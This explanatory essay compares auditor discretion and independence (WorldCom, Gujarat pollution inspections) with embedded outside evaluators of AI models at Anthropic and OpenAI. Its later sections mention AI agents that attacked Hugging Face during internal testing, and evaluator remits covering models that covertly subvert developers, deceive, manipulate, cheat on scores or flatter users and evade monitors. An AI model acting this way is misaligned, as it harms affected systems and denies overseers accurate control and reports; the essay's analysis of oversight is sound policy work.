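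In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They studied companies that had to find new auditors after Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest audit firms, collapsed in 2002. These companies came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the economists compared them with other companies to reach their estimate. They call it cautious because even close scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

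### WorldCom's internal auditors

Arthur Andersen audited the American telephone company WorldCom. WorldCom's internal auditors mostly examined whether departments ran efficiently and left the financial statements to Andersen. In the spring of 2002 their head, Cynthia Cooper, extended their work to the company's accounts for capital spending.

The team found large transfers that nobody could support with documents. WorldCom paid other telephone companies to carry its calls, and its accountants had recorded part of this running cost as purchases of long-lasting equipment. This made profit look higher, because a $100 machine that lasts ten years reduces profit by only about $10 a year, while a $100 running cost reduces this year's profit by the full $100. On June 25, WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion in this way. The company was bankrupt within a month, and investigators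 later found that the fraud was much larger.

The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead. Some of the accountants who made the false entries had objected to them long before, but they had raised their objections with the people who wanted the entries. Cooper could choose what to examine, and she also had expertise, access to the accounting system and a route around the finance chief. Without that route, her team might have found the same entries and got no further than the accountants did.

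Andersen's auditors had less access to WorldCom's records than Cooper's team, so the case is not a clean comparison of people with and without discretion. The case is also famous because Cooper's team found fraud by going beyond its usual remit, and we would not have heard of an internal auditor who did the same and found nothing.

### Extra pollution inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested the choice of where to look on a much larger scale. The state's pollution regulator didn't have enough inspectors to visit every industrial plant often, and officials normally decided which ones to visit. They could order a plant that broke the limits to close but couldn't simply fine it, so they tended to save the costly penalties for the worst polluters.

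The researchers worked with the regulator on a sample of 960 plants and randomly assigned about half to a treatment group, which received roughly twice as many inspections as the other plants over two years. They required the regulator to spread the extra inspections at random across the treatment group, so officials could not choose where they went. The regulator continued its usual inspections in both groups. Afterwards, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in each group, so the results didn't depend on the inspectors' reports.

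Plants in the treatment group received twice as many inspections but complied with the limits only slightly more often. The regulator cited them for more violations but was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them. The extra inspections had turned up fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials chose themselves.

A small example shows why that could happen. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make 30 visits. If a lottery picks the plants, inspectors will reach three of the extreme polluters on average. If officials know enough to include nine of the ten in their 30 visits, they will reach three times as many. The other plants may break the limits too, but they have little to fear from a regulator that rarely punishes ordinary violations.

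The treatment both added inspections and took away the regulator's choice of where to send them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the regulator knows each plant's pollution only imperfectly and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. Plants then weigh the cost of cleaning up against the risk of a penalty. The random inspections let the researchers measure the effect of an additional visit when nobody has picked the plant.

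According to the model, the regulator heavily targeted the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest. Those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants would receive less than one. Inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

This is the strongest evidence in these cases that discretion over where to look has value, because random assignment removes the problem that dirty plants attract more inspectors. But the factor of three comes from the model, not from a direct comparison of plants, so it depends on the model describing officials' aims and plants' reactions reasonably well. The alternative to discretion was also a lottery, and a written rule that sent inspectors to plants with bad records or many complaints might have captured much of the benefit by using some of the same information.

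The people who chose which plants to inspect were also not always the people who inspected them. An inspector who follows a schedule visits plants chosen by an official or by lottery. The experiment supports letting an informed organisation direct its inspectors, but whether each inspector should choose the next plant is a separate question.

### Bribery, favouritism and blind spots

An official who can choose which plants to inspect can take bribes for that choice. A plant might pay to stay off the list, or the official might visit a dirty plant repeatedly because its owner has the most reason to pay. Random visits make these deals harder because nobody can promise that the inspectors will stay away.

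In Gujarat, officials' visits to plants they chose themselves found more extreme polluters and led to larger cuts in pollution, which presumably wouldn't have happened if bribery had dominated their choices. This suggests that, on balance, the benefit of the officials' knowledge outweighed the harm from any favouritism, though it doesn't rule out bribery in particular cases. The balance could easily be different somewhere more corrupt. Brazil's federal government chose towns for anti-corruption audits by public lottery, which kept politicians from steering the auditors towards opponents. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) estimate in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* that a past audit reduced a town's later corruption by 8%.

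Gujarat had a worse problem with private auditors. Each plant had to choose and pay its own auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by the economists who ran the inspection experiment, found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particles in the air, when 59% really were. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

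The researchers made the changes at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. But the auditors under both arrangements had much the same training and followed the same measuring procedure. They knew how to measure pollution, and they reported it honestly when the plant no longer chose who got the work.

Even an honest regulator can have blind spots, because it learns little about plants it never visits. Mixing random inspections with targeted ones would help. Suppose a regulator with 1,000 plants can make 2,000 visits a year and sets aside 200 for plants drawn at random. Each plant then has a 20% chance of a random visit each year and a 67% chance of at least one in five years. The regulator has a tenth fewer visits to target, but it learns how often the plants it trusts deserve that trust.

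### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators of AI models usually received a model shortly before its release. OpenAI described this as open-ended testing in which outside teams applied their own methods, but those teams could see little of how the company had trained or monitored the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because that incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this argument because it now markets itself partly as an embedded evaluator. The argument is still right, since the attack happened while OpenAI was testing its agents internally.

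In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies backed the idea of placing outside evaluators on their premises. Anthropic went first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says the aim is to narrow the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

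Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides which passages fall into them. According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

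Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this, and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. That removes the most obvious of the incentives that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and critics have compared the arrangement to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry.

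METR soon published a test of how the terms work. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

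Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A statement at the top says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. That right was broader than the "narrow" categories in Anthropic's announcement, perhaps because the work had begun two months earlier. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what kind of evidence was missing.

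The subject probably made this worse than usual, because rivals would like to know how a company speeds up its research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot earlier in the year at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The right to declare a redaction matters a lot in both cases, because without it readers couldn't tell whether a report relied on evidence that nobody outside can see.

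### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI started from a tighter specification. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine how the company aligns, safeguards and monitors its models. The details below come from the organisations and from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes the announcement at length.

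| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, testing four agreed claims |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on scores | Six weeks, with selected tests and a handful of models |
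| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

METR's assignment leaves the most room for finding unforeseen failures. It explicitly includes failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and METR can change its searches and experiments as it learns. But OpenAI and METR agreed on a single training run, so METR will not find a fault that exists only in another one. Apollo's four claims include that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. A claim is useful for an evaluator to test because it can be false in ways nobody listed. But testing these claims focuses six people on subversion rather than on other failures, such as a chatbot flattering its users.

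Transluce, a nonprofit research group, examines the tests themselves, which is the job most likely to reveal what they leave out. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

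Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics said OpenAI fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

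Conversations with employees may matter more than any other kind of access. Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Two OpenAI employees, for example, knew before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring some tests. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee with something awkward to tell them may not want them to make that request.

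OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo publishes. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the pilot.

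The most restrictive term for Transluce bars it from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. If Transluce had found that model's faults under these terms, the public report would have left them out. The full version would have gone to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee, somewhat as Cynthia Cooper could go around the finance chief at WorldCom. But Cooper was an employee, whereas a visiting team leaves after six weeks.

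Even a free and well-informed evaluator may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners overstates the evaluators' power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices. METR and the other evaluators can tell the public more than an examiner usually can, but they have access because a company invited them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details, and an evaluator hoping to be invited back has some reason to be agreeable.

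EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to have a proposal for government help with such programmes by mid-December. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, how much they can see and what keeps them independent. The audit experiment in Gujarat suggests looking at whether the proposal would have someone other than the company choose the evaluators and arrange checks of their work.
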